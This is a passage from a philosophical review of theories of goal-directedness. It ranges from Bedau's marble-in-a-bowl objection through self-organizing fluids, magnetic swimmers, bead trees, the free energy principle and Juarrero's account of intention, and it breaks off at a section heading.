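Flint excludes a billiard table because nudging one moving ball changes where all the balls come to rest. But this exclusion depends on the choice of target set. If the target set is all states in which the balls are still, friction brings the table there from any start and after any nudge, and these states are a tiny fraction of all combinations of position and speed. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, accepts such cases as "boring optimization" and treats agents as the more interesting class.

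### Bedau and the marble in the bowl

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, thinks this consequence ruins the approach. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and returns after a push, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. The same is true of a damped pendulum in gusty wind, but nobody thinks either has a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel himself conceded that if every process that restores an equilibrium were goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

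Bedau argues that whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on whether people care about its end state. There are surely undiscovered organisms with goals that interest nobody, he says, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. Nagel tried to distinguish systems with goals from those without by their complexity. He required a system's variables to be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of another. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings.

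Requiring that at least two independent variables govern the system would exclude the simple marble and the simple pendulum, but it would still admit pendulums that have no goal. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, the pendulum's length varies with air temperature, which is independent of gravity. If the pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, gravity varies slightly with altitude, and so with air pressure.

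In both of these, however, gravity alone brings the bob back, whereas the kidneys and muscles both help to restore the blood's water content. So perhaps a goal requires two independent restoring forces. Bedau then gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob towards the lowest point. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood.

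On another reading, the forces that disturb a system must be independent of those that restore it. All the pendulums fail this condition, since the laws of physics tie the two together. But so does almost everything that does have a goal, because a working regulator is built to match each disturbance with an equal correction. Nagel therefore revised the condition to ignore any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the balance comes from how the machine is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same reasoning applies to the marble in the bowl. If the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so the bowl's structure was also bringing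 about the balance, and the marble passes Nagel's revised test.

A last attempt requires the causal link between disturbance and correction to be complex and indirect. Bedau responds with the example of a pendulum on a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the length of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum meets the requirement but still has no goal.

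These examples show that adding complexity of the kinds Nagel had in mind doesn't produce a goal. They don't prove that no description of a system's dynamics could ever be enough for a goal, a claim Bedau argues for elsewhere. They also persuade only people who agree that pendulums lack goals. Flint has already accepted the ball in the valley, so Bedau needs another reason to persuade him. Nagel gave one, which is that a term covering almost every process that settles down tells us little about any of them.

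### Bedau's own diagnosis

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but its return to the bottom now contributes to a goal because it benefits the creature or the people. Putting the bowl inside a larger, more complicated system is not enough to create a goal. A solar system with many planets and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

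Bedau holds that something can benefit a thing only if that thing has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else wants. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water, but the water isn't good for the vortex. Bedau treats value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and allows that the condition may be met if an appropriate person believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable.

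Even this weaker condition has trouble with a case that Tugby takes from a 1950 paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener. A weapon turns out to be organised so that it kills innocent people, though nobody, including its designer, intended this and it may benefit nobody. Bedau could say that the weapon's real goal is the one its designer had in mind and that it pursues this goal badly, but that would seem implausible to anyone fleeing the weapon. He also doesn't explain why plants have interests and vortices do not, which he says would require a theory of value. Some theorists trace such interests to the way organisms maintain themselves.

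### Flames, hurricanes and simulated creatures

Heylighen's definition excludes the marble and the damped pendulum without mentioning value, because both come to rest at equilibrium. *Goal-directedness*, an earlier Principia Cybernetica Web entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, says that a stable system returns to its resting state without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This improves on Nagel's last condition. A bowl uses no energy to keep a marble at the bottom, but a boiler must burn gas all night to keep a room at 20 degrees when it is freezing outside.

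Requiring a flow of energy still admits doubtful cases. A candle flame settles at much the same height whether a match or a lighter lit it. It recovers from a light draught, but a strong one puts it out, which amounts to leaving the basin of attraction. A hurricane draws energy from warm seawater and can regain its form after crossing an island. A loose road sign can flutter steadily in a constant wind, but few people would say that it has the goal of fluttering. Convection cells form again after someone stirs the fluid, and Bedau's bath vortex is another example. All of these seem to be far-from-equilibrium attractors, at least while the energy supply lasts.

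Heylighen has two ways to respond. He refers to attractors with "the necessary degree of resilience", so he could say that a flame recovers from too few kinds of disturbance. That would make the definition a matter of degree, and a hurricane might still qualify because it withstands a great deal. He could also accept these systems as primitive cases of goal-directedness. His research group's project page, CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, is consistent with this second response. It suggests that goal-directedness tends to organise itself out of any sufficiently rich set of interactions, including physical ones. Deacon and García-Valdecasas are stricter. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, they hold that single self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves, as a flame does by using up its wax.

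The energy requirement also gives odd results for software. Lenia is a simulated world like the Game of Life, but its cells can take any value from 0 to 1. Some of its patterns glide while keeping their shape. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) treat each of these "creatures" as an attractor. They hid regions of the grid, so that nearby cells had to update without information from there, and released four creatures into ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions or skirt along them, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died on contact.

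To find out why, Cool and colleagues hid small patches of the creatures' bodies. Hiding a patch on one side generally turned a creature toward the other side. Creatures made large turns only when they became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures change direction to serve a more fundamental goal, preserving their shape. The results also fit a plainer description, in which each attractor includes the creature's shape at every heading, so a disturbance can permanently change the heading while the shape recovers.

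Lenia's rule contains no energy or temperature, so its creatures are neither near equilibrium nor far from it. Under Heylighen's definition, they therefore have no goals, however flexibly they behave, unless we count the electricity used by the computer running Lenia. Counting it would mean that a simulated marble in a bowl also has a goal, because the computer simulating it uses electricity too.

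*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. The room alone drifts towards the temperature outside, but the room together with its boiler, thermostat and gas supply has an attractor at 20 degrees. The paper also argues that goal-directed behaviour requires entropy to fall, because many possible starting states end in a few, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. The marble also meets this requirement, since it loses its energy to the bowl and the air as heat and its possible positions narrow to one.

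### Reaching the wrong state, or none

Bedau's second objection to accepting every equilibrium system as goal-directed is that a malfunctioning system would be directed to the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a sensor that reads 5 degrees too low. It heats the room until the sensor reads 20, which happens at 25, and it returns the room to 25 whenever someone opens a window. If a goal is an attractor, the thermostat's goal is 25 degrees and it is working correctly. The same definition implies that the machine whose corrections are two and a half times as large as its errors has no goal, because its target is not an attractor. Yet Tugby counts machines that overshoot and never recover as goal-directed.

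An engineer would look for the goal inside the controller. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes a feedback controller as having a built-in goal and a comparator, which checks the current state against that goal. The thermostat with the bad sensor still has an internal setting of 20, so one can say that 20 is its goal and that it fails to reach it. This account also excludes marbles and flames, which have no such setting. But it makes the goal a part of the mechanism, and the temperature at which the room settles is at best evidence of that goal. The account also does not cover every fault. If a loose dial shows 20 while the internal setting is 25, only the wishes of the user or the designer make 25 wrong. Those wishes are themselves goals, and as Tugby points out, a theory that relies on them explains one purposive notion by another.

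Some systems fail to reach a goal only because they never get the chance. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The same posture would fit waiting for a bird. The usual answer is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. The attractor view already includes this answer, because a basin contains states that the system may never visit, and the system's rule determines where it would go from each of them.

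The view has more difficulty with goals that people reach and then leave behind. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) expresses the idea that a goal state is an attractor through two conditions: an individual who enters the goal state remains there forever, and the goal, once reached, stays the same. But a climber who reaches a summit leaves it within the hour. Her goal could instead be described as having climbed the mountain, which will remain true whatever she does next. But it will also remain true that she sneezed on the way up, so permanence can't explain why only the first was her goal.

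### Dispositions, fields and represented goals

Tugby compares theories of goals with theories of dispositions such as fragility. A fragile glass can't be defined simply as one that would break if dropped, because a glass inside thick packing is still fragile and would survive the fall. Adding "unless something prevents it" handles this case but risks making the definition empty, since it then amounts to little more than "the glass breaks unless it doesn't". Tugby finds that attempts to define goals by what a system would do face very similar difficulties. He therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real disposition, or power, that can't be reduced to patterns of behaviour. A system could then have a goal that it never reaches, just as a fragile glass may never break. However, this gives up what Nagel was trying to achieve, and it doesn't by itself settle whether a flame has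 the power.

In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) treat the possibility of failure as central to goal-directedness. Squirrels eat most acorns, and lions miss more gazelles than they catch. If success were certain, there would be no point in saying that an acorn aims to become an oak or that a lion tries to catch its prey. In their theory, a larger "field" directs a smaller entity inside it, as a sugar gradient might guide a bacterium. The entity has some freedom within the field, even if every event is determined. They compare the entity to a helium atom in a drifting balloon. The atom can be anywhere inside, while the balloon sets the average position of all the atoms.

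Babcock and McShea extend this to purely physical systems, and a marble in a bowl under gravity seems to qualify. They appear to accept the equilibrium cases that Bedau wanted to exclude. The biologist Ernst Mayr had distinguished organisms, whose behaviour is controlled by a built-in program, from falling rocks and cooling iron, which merely follow natural laws. This distinction would exclude both the marble and the flame. Babcock and McShea regard it as an unnecessary attempt to protect goals from determinism.

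Another option is to keep a purely causal notion of goals but claim less for it. Behaviour can be implicitly goal-directed if its causal structure makes it converge coherently on a result ("coherent dynamical convergence"), whether or not anything in the system represents that result. Explicit goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal. Implicit and explicit goals can differ. When a trained hawk hunts a rabbit to please a master who is no longer there, its movements converge on the rabbit, but its explicit goal, if it has one, is to please him. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly notes that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor without anticipating anything. Some explicit goals cannot be attractors. An inventor may spend decades trying to build a perpetual motion machine, although no physical trajectory leads to one.

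## The view that self-organizing systems behave as if they had intentions

Under Heylighen's definition, flames and hurricanes have goals, because each is an attractor sustained by a flow of energy. A more cautious view holds only that such systems behave as if they intended their end states. A vivid example comes from Argonne National Laboratory, where the physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains, some of which swam around the dish and grew by picking up loose spheres. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) quotes a *Wired* article that describes one of these "surface swimmers" as acting hungry and includes Aranson's joke about its bad temper.

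### How the swimmers form and move

The spheres are about 90 micrometres across, roughly the width of a hair, and each is a small permanent magnet. In a typical run, the field points up and then down fifty times a second. *Model for Dynamic Self-Assembled Magnetic Surface Structures* (Belkin, Glatz and colleagues, 2010) explains how the field twists each sphere back and forth, which stirs the water and raises ripples on its surface, and how neighbouring spheres attract each other end to end and form short chains.

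Where the surface slopes, the vertical field has a component along the slope, which aligns the chains. This component points in opposite directions on the two sides of a ripple, so chains on the same side lie parallel and form a segment, and neighboring segments point in opposite directions. A snake is a row of these segments. As they rock, they pump water out at both ends of the snake, creating a pair of large vortices at each end. The snake stays in place while the two pairs are equally strong.

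Snezhko and Belkin found that above a critical frequency this balance becomes unstable and the snake begins to swim. Attaching a floating bead to one end also makes the snake swim, because the bead suppresses the vortices there.

Belkin and colleagues simulated all this with equations for the water and the magnetic particles. Starting from 225 particles scattered at random, the simulation produced a snake. When they added one large non-magnetic particle to 64 magnetic ones, the flow pushed it to the edge of the group, where it attached to one end of the snake and turned it into a swimmer. Snakes formed only when the particles' magnetism lay within a certain range. Below it no chains appeared, and above it the particles formed long chains and closed rings. *Viscosity control of the dynamic self-assembly in ferromagnetic suspensions* (2013) reports that in experiments with thicker liquids,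 star-shaped clusters called "asters" replaced the snakes.

The equations include magnetic attraction and currents that carry particles, so a swimmer could collect whatever it happens to pass, but none of them makes it look for spheres. If it were hunting, one would expect it to turn towards nearby spheres more often than by chance. In *Mixing fluid by self-propelled objects*, Belkin, Snezhko and colleagues describe the swimmers as moving erratically, which fits collecting better than hunting. Hunger is a natural description of the videos, but it probably doesn't predict where a swimmer will go.

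### Patterns that reduce a gradient

*Intentionality in non-equilibrium systems?* (Tschacher and Haken, 2007) offers a reason why such patterns look purposeful. Its main example is a thin layer of fluid between a warm plate below and a cool plate above. When the temperature difference is small, heat passes upwards by conduction and the fluid stays still. Warm fluid that drifts upwards is lighter than its new surroundings and tends to keep rising, but friction slows it and it soon loses its extra heat. Above a threshold temperature difference, buoyancy overcomes these effects and the fluid organises itself into rolls that carry warm fluid up and cool fluid down. The threshold is about one degree for water 5 millimetres deep, and eight times higher at half that depth.

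Close to the threshold, one number can describe the rolls. Let A be the speed of the circulation, positive if a given roll turns clockwise and negative if it turns the other way, and let ε measure how far the heating exceeds the threshold. In suitable units,

dA/dt = εA − A³

If ε is negative, any circulation dies away. If ε is 0.25, A = 0 is unstable and the circulation settles at 0.5 or −0.5. When ε is 1, this is the double-well equation, so its two end states can represent the two directions a roll can turn.

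In synergetics, Haken's theory of self-organization, ε is a control parameter, which is set from outside, and A is an order parameter, which summarises the coordinated motion of countless molecules. Tschacher and Haken point out that the order parameter also affects the control parameter. The temperature difference produces the rolls, and the rolls carry heat faster than conduction does, which tends to reduce the temperature difference, so the environment has to supply more heat to maintain it. Because forming a pattern serves to reduce the gradient that caused it, they say that it may "look" intentional. They add that if several patterns could reduce the gradient, the most efficient one will appear.

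The main attraction of this view is that it explains why the fluid seems to have intentions without attributing a mind to it. It also suggests how functions could have begun in physical systems before there were organisms. But saying that the fluid wants to even out its temperature does little to help predict its behavior. An observer cannot use that description to work out the threshold at which rolls form, how wide they will be, or which way they will turn.

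### Beim Graben's hierarchy

Beim Graben builds on Tschacher and Haken to specify when Dennett's intentional stance applies. He sorts systems into four classes: physical systems, nonlinear dissipative nonequilibrium systems, intentional systems, and true believers. Belonging to one class is necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the next.

Moving from a lower-level description to a higher-level one also requires a condition of stability and an observer's choice of which details to ignore. Beim Graben takes this idea, "contextual emergence", from Robert Bishop and Harald Atmanspacher, and uses temperature as his model case. A list of molecular motions does not include temperature, but one can define it by considering only bodies in thermal equilibrium. This works because equilibrium is reflexive (each body is in equilibrium with itself), symmetric (if A is in equilibrium with B, then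 B is with A) and transitive (if A is in equilibrium with B and B is with C, then A is with C). These properties sort bodies into groups whose members all have the same temperature.

He gives a reason for each necessary condition. An intentional system must be physical because something has to embody it. It must be out of equilibrium because the only desire one could attribute to a lectern, or to a frictionless pendulum endlessly repeating the same swing, is to carry on as it is. It must be nonlinear because linear systems do little except oscillate and settle down, and only nonlinear processes can form a pattern that stands out from its surroundings as an individual. It must be dissipative because such a pattern maintains itself by turning energy into heat, which gives it a function that one can describe from the design stance.

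A damped pendulum meets these conditions until it comes to rest. Beim Graben therefore adds that energy must keep flowing in from outside, and that the system must be at a critical point where it has more than one way to dissipate that energy.

For the laws of fluids, the stability condition is that each small volume of water can be treated as if it were in equilibrium, even though the water as a whole is not. This lets physicists describe the flow without tracking molecules. For patterns such as the snakes, the condition is symmetry, meaning that swapping any two nickel spheres leaves the same snake. For intentional systems, it is an extended version of the second law of thermodynamics, under which a system takes the best available route to reducing the gradients imposed on it. A system that counts as a true believer must also still count as one when the observers change places.

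Almost any object larger than a molecule meets the condition on patterns. A lectern does, for example, because it remains the same lectern when two of its carbon atoms are swapped. The other requirements therefore have to rule out the objects to which the view doesn't apply.

### Does a system have to be nonlinear?

A simple controller seeks a target using a linear rule:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

Here x* is the target and k is a positive number. The distance from the target shrinks as e^(−kt). With k equal to 1 and a target of 20, a run that starts at 10 reaches 19.5 after three units of time. The controller corrects any disturbance in the same way. Anyone can also give the controller a new target by changing x*, which isn't possible with the double well as it stands.

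A linear rule cannot produce a choice between separate end states. If a linear system could rest at two different points, its rate of change would be zero everywhere on the straight line through them, so neither point would attract its neighbours on that line. Nonlinearity allows a convection roll to settle into either direction of rotation, and allows a pattern to appear suddenly at a threshold.

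But a linear system can have something that works like a false belief. Add a variable z, the controller's estimate of the temperature, which it corrects using a sensor whose reading is wrong by b:

dz/dt = L(x + b − z)

dx/dt = −k(z − x*)

When L is positive, x* is 20 and b is −5, this system is the thermostat with the faulty sensor. Its estimate settles at 20 while the room settles at 25. Someone who knows that the controller aims for 20 and takes the room to be at 20 can predict that it will leave the room at 25. In Dennett's terms, this explains more than anything one can say about convection rolls, even though both of the thermostat's equations are linear.

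Dennett's own example for the intentional stance, the chess computer, did not assemble itself. So if beim Graben replied that a controller is an individual only because somebody built it, whereas a swimmer assembles itself, that would be a good reason to think that self-assembly requires nonlinearity, but not that the stance does. No real controller is perfectly linear, because every heater has a maximum output, but by that standard nearly every physical object is nonlinear, and the condition would no longer separate candidates for the stance from anything else.

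### Do systems take the best route?

Beim Graben relies on the ecologists Eric Schneider and James Kay for the step from pattern to intentional system. They wrote that systems moved away from equilibrium "will utilize all avenues available to counter the applied gradients". Beim Graben equates this with Dennett's assumption of rationality. On this reading, a heated fluid behaves rationally when it "prefers" rolls to conduction, as does a snake when it "prefers" swimming to staying still.

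The ordinary second law is much weaker. It implies that physical processes produce entropy, but it doesn't determine how fast or by which route. Firewood can sit in a shed for years surrounded by oxygen, although burning would release its energy in an hour. A defender of the restated law could say that burning is not an available route until someone strikes a match. But if "available" just means that the system takes the route, no observation could contradict the restated law. Testing it requires identifying the alternatives in advance and measuring them.

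Which route counts as best also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Heat flowing at a rate Q from a plate at temperature T₁ to a cooler one at T₂ produces entropy at the rate

Q(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

Whether convection rolls raise or lower entropy production depends on what is held fixed. If both temperatures are fixed, the rolls increase the heat flow Q, so entropy production rises. If the heater supplies a constant Q, the rolls bring the two temperatures closer together, so entropy production falls.

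Some researchers think a general principle of this kind holds. The University of Illinois' *Nanotubes self-organize and wiggle* presents an experiment with carbon nanotubes in a strong electric field as a demonstration that systems maximise entropy production. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed a related idea, that driven matter drifts into arrangements it reached by absorbing and dissipating energy, but in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* he calls this a hypothesized mechanism. It is too early to treat either idea as a law of nature.

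Even if beim Graben had a proven law, it would not establish all of Dennett's assumption, which allows a rational agent to take a bad route because it has been misled. Convection rolls respond to the actual temperatures, so someone who predicts their behavior by attributing a desire to them does not also need to attribute a belief.

### Beads that seem to seek energy

The best measurements bearing on the restated law come from *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system* (Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon, 2015). The researchers put between 10 and 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, into a 15-centimetre dish of oil. They hung one electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil, placed a grounded metal ring around the dish, and applied between 15,000 and 30,000 volts. The beads moved outwards from the centre and formed strings. Eventually one string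 touched the ring, and the beads became a single tree with swaying branches.

Kondepudi and colleagues tracked the rate of entropy production, which here is voltage times current divided by temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and about 295 kelvin, for example, the rate is 4.4 millijoules per kelvin per second. The rate jumped when a tree touched the ring. Repeated trials at about 26,000 volts produced trees of very different shapes, but the final rate was nearly the same each time.

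They then interfered with the trees. With the upper electrode off-centre, they used two plastic gates to confine a tree to a part of the ring where it drew less current. When they opened a gate, the tree moved to where it drew more. They also tilted the dish by 5 degrees for five seconds. The tree slid to a worse position and went back once the dish was level. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, a tree came up to the edge of the coating, then backed away. If they broke off a branch, the beads joined up again, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current recovered.

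Twenty beads could also form ten trees of two beads or five trees of four. The rate of entropy production was higher when the trees were fewer and longer, and highest with a single tree of twenty beads. Short trees tended to regroup into longer ones, but only after the experimenters tilted the dish for ten seconds. Without the tilt, the beads could remain in an arrangement that dissipated less, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems use every available avenue.

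These interventions make a stronger case for goal-like behaviour than the swimmers do, because they tested how the trees responded to a disturbance. They don't show that entropy production is the goal, because the voltage was fixed and the oil's temperature varied by less than a tenth of a degree, so entropy production rose and fell with the current. Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledge that current or resistance would have been equally good measures, and say they chose entropy production because it applies to every nonequilibrium system.

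They also report that earlier researchers, using 400 to 1,200 smaller beads, described a similar set-up as ending in a state of minimum dissipation. The two descriptions need not conflict, because lowering the resistance raises the power at a fixed voltage (V²/R) but lowers it at a fixed current (I²R).

The movements might have a simpler explanation. The electric field pulls on the beads, and more current probably flows where the field is stronger, so a tree that moved toward the strongest pull would usually draw more current too. An experiment that put the strongest pull and the largest current in different places could show which one the tree follows. A peer reviewer of later work on the trees, in comments published by MDPI as *Review Reports*, suggested hand-building structures that should have even lower resistance, such as trees with trunks two beads wide. If these fell apart, or never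 formed by themselves, that would count against the idea that the system maximises entropy production.

Kondepudi and colleagues say that no established theory explains which systems evolve towards higher dissipation. An ordinary resistor at a constant voltage evolves towards lower dissipation, because its resistance rises as it heats up, which reduces its entropy production.

### The test for true believers

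If heated fluid and swimmers only behave as if they had beliefs and desires, they must differ from people in some way. Beim Graben proposes that a true believer's status doesn't depend on who is observing. He defines this by the same three properties that define temperature. A true believer can take the intentional stance towards itself. If A can take it towards B, then B can take it towards A. If A can take it towards B, and B towards C, then A can take it towards C.

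The test excludes swimmers and convection rolls, since neither can take a stance towards anything. But it also seems to exclude young infants. A mother can predict that her three-month-old will cry because he wants milk, but he probably doesn't predict her actions from her beliefs and desires, so symmetry fails. It also fails for a dog that can't follow its owner's plans, and for Dennett's chess computer. Most people think that a hungry baby really wants milk, which counts against the reply that infants are only potential believers.

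Language models raise the opposite problem. A model can write that a customer will complain because she thinks she was overcharged, and it can describe its own output in terms of what it was trying to do. If taking the stance means producing descriptions that predict behaviour well, a good enough model passes the test whether or not it has beliefs. If taking the stance means believing that someone has certain beliefs, the model passes only if it already has beliefs itself, so nobody can use the test to find out whether it does.

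It is doubtful that understanding is transitive, even among adults. Suppose Ana understands Ben, and Ben understands his twin sister, who communicates with him in a private sign language. Ana may be unable to understand the sister, but nobody would conclude from this that any of the three lacks beliefs.

Beim Graben adds this test because Dennett remarks that the intentional stance sometimes works for the wrong reasons, which suggests that some intentional systems are not true believers. But Dennett's definition requires only reliable prediction, so both the infant and the chess computer count as true believers. Beim Graben is right that observers can disagree about a system, but observing others is an additional skill, and a creature may well want things without having it.

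### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is much more general. According to the principle, a system with a steady state and a suitable boundary looks as if it infers what is going on around it and prefers certain conditions to others. Free energy here is a quantity from statistics. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that it is not the free energy of physics.

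The part about preference is easy to see in the linear controller. Suppose random noise disturbs x with the same strength at every value of x. Over a long time, the values form a bell curve around the target. The "surprise" of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is lowest at the target and rises on either side. Apart from the noise, x always moves toward lower surprise. For the double well with the same kind of noise, the surprise is V divided by the noise strength, plus a constant. In both cases one can say the system prefers unsurprising states.

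Here, however, a system "prefers" a state only in the sense that it is often found there, as the faulty thermostat is at 25 degrees. With several variables, the motion can also include a circulating part. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes one component of the flow that pushes the system towards probable states and a circulating component that moves it between states without changing their probabilities.

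The claim about inference needs a boundary. Friston's theory divides everything into external states, internal states, and a "Markov blanket" of sensory and active states between them. In the case of vision, the position of an object is external, the signal on the retina belongs to the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is internal. If one knows the state of the blanket, learning the internal state should give no further information about the external one. Each blanket state b then has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. Matching them up lets a theorist read the internal state as encoding a probability distribution q over external states y. The free energy is

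F = −log p(b) + D(q, p(y|b))

D measures how far q is from the true distribution of y given b, and it is zero when they agree. A system can lower F by making q more accurate, which looks like perception, or by changing b to something more probable, which looks like action.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the conditions for this argument. They studied noisy linear systems with weak connections between their parts, because these allow exact calculations and the theory ought to work for them if it works for anything. (This also tells against beim Graben's requirement of nonlinearity, since the inferential reading was designed mainly for systems whose states follow a bell curve, and most of these are linear.)

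They found that a physical boundary does not guarantee a statistical one. Consider three variables, a sensor s, an interior x and an exterior y, with independent noise of equal strength added to each:

ds/dt = −s, dx/dt = −x + s, dy/dt = −y + s

The interior and the exterior do not affect each other, and both respond only to the sensor. But across all the moments when s has a particular value, x and y still have a correlation of 0.2, because the sensor's earlier values influenced both and can't be determined from its present value. So s is not a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that exact blankets arise in such systems only for special combinations of connections.

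The argument also requires that the circulating part of the flow does not cross the boundary. In the systems studied, this forces each connection across a boundary to be equally strong in both directions. Living things rarely meet this condition. A cell's membrane treats what comes in differently from what goes out, and a bird watching the weather doesn't affect it as much as the weather affects the bird.

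Aguilera and colleagues' most damaging objection applies even when the other conditions hold. The theory relies on an average rate of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. This differs from the rate at which the average state changes, because averaging discards the system's history. In one example, a system spirals in towards zero while the averaged flow points away from zero. In their simulations, a variable driven by the averaged flow soon diverged from the true one, even with very little noise. In more recent versions of the theory, systems are claimed only to perform inference on average, but Aguilera and colleagues reply that we may learn almost nothing from such an average about what any one system does.

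Defenders of the principle have conceded some of the criticism. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the derivations he discusses are largely correct and that the usual formulation doesn't suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that the principle will survive if probabilities are assigned to whole paths through time instead of to states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) extends this approach, tracing many of the criticisms to the assumption of a fixed blanket and arguing that the path-based version needs no assumptions about a steady state. This would help the principle apply to organisms, which exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving boundaries.

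The change creates a problem for anyone interested in preferences, because the steady state had defined them. If the preferred course is now the most likely path, a system prefers whatever it will probably do, and it is hard to see how it could fail to get what it prefers. A related objection, known as the "Markov blanket trick", is that theorists can draw a boundary after the fact and then describe any behaviour as inference.

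One way to answer that objection is to fix the boundary in advance and check whether the condition holds. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) sets up this test in a simulated chemical reaction where spots of concentrated material grow and divide. The flow of chemicals defines the boundary, and known equations govern all of the simulation's variables, of which there are about two million. A spot that keeps dividing is a hard case for the principle because its boundary has to form again after each division.

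## The view that an intention is a state of the agent's own dynamics

A man walks to the post office to send a parcel and finds the door locked. On the fourth view, his intention to send the parcel was a state of his body and brain that was present when he set out and shaped his steps until he reached the door. Theories that identify a goal with an end state have to explain his intention by what he would have done if the door had been open, because he never sent the parcel.

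This view also answers the old worry, which Barandiaran and Rama raise in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, that a goal would have to affect present behavior from the future. The intention to send the parcel exists now, and only the sending lies in the future.

The double well illustrates the difference. Suppose the system rests at −1 and some part of it applies a constant push of 0.5, which is strong enough to dislodge it. The push starts x moving right while x is still far from where it will end up. If someone clamps x at −1, the push remains, just as the man's intention remained at the locked door. Nothing about the number 0.5 makes the push an intention, and the hard part of the theory is explaining what would.

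Ecological psychologists, who study how people and animals guide their movements by what they currently perceive, have a good example of guidance without future causes. In 1976 David Lee worked out how a driver could stop at a line without knowing her speed or distance. She can use τ, which is her distance from the line divided by her speed. She can get τ from vision alone, because it equals the image size of something at the line divided by the rate at which that image grows. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, τ is 2 seconds. If she brakes so that τ falls by half a second every second, the car slows at a steady 5 metres per second squared and stops at the line.

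A driver who means to stop at a barrier and one who means to crash through it see the same growing image as they approach, but only the first brakes, so what a driver sees can't determine her movement by itself. Robert Shaw and Jeffrey Kinsella-Shaw (1988) treated intention as a constraint on action. Many paths are physically possible from where the driver is, and her intention selects those that lead to a particular place at a particular time.

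### Juarrero's landscape

Alicia Juarrero's *Dynamics in Action* (2000), which condenses her 1999 book of the same name, gives the most developed philosophical version of this idea. She blames the difficulty of explaining action on Aristotle's assumption that nothing can move itself and modern philosophers' assumption that every cause works like one billiard ball striking another. Together, these assumptions make an intention a separate event that starts the body moving and then plays no further part. But someone threading a needle keeps correcting her hand until the thread is through, so whatever guides her has to last as long as the action does.

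Juarrero proposes instead that an intention works as a constraint, meaning that it changes the probabilities of what happens next. In English, once the letters "tio" appear near the end of a noun, the next letter is very unlikely to be an "a". The letters exert no force on each other, but the probability of each depends on its neighbours. Such constraints also create possibilities, since a language in which any letter could follow any other would have no words.

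Juarrero pictures a person's dispositions as a landscape in which the valleys are attractors. A deeper valley is harder to leave, and a broader one allows more variation in behaviour. Forming an intention reshapes this landscape. When someone decides to greet a neighbour, waving and saying hello become more likely and turning away less likely. She defines the valleys by how probable each state is, so their depths describe how the person tends to behave. The depths of V in the double well, by contrast, depended on which function one chose.

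The philosopher Mario Bunge had already argued that a whole can't act on its parts, because a level of organisation is a set and sets don't do anything. Juarrero replies that he assumes all causes are collisions. She may be right, but one can object without assuming this. If each nerve cell's activity follows from its own state and inputs, the landscape could simply summarise what the cells do together, as the speed of a convection roll summarises the motion of molecules. Dennett could accept an intention that was a useful summary of this sort, but Juarrero holds that the whole's influence on its parts is real and doesn't merely reflect how we describe them.

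She also allows that every self-organizing system, including a hurricane, is goal-directed to some degree. People differ from hurricanes because meaning shapes their landscapes. A man may greet his neighbour because ignoring her would be rude, and nothing in a hurricane corresponds to that reason. But a valley in a landscape doesn't have a meaning just because it is deep. Juarrero points to artificial neural networks as evidence that the organisation of a system's dynamics can carry meaning. This is promising, but it leaves most of how dynamics carry meaning unexplained. Collier, in a 2002 review also titled *Dynamics in Action*, called her approach the most original he had seen, though he found some of its details vague.

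### When a desire succeeds by accident

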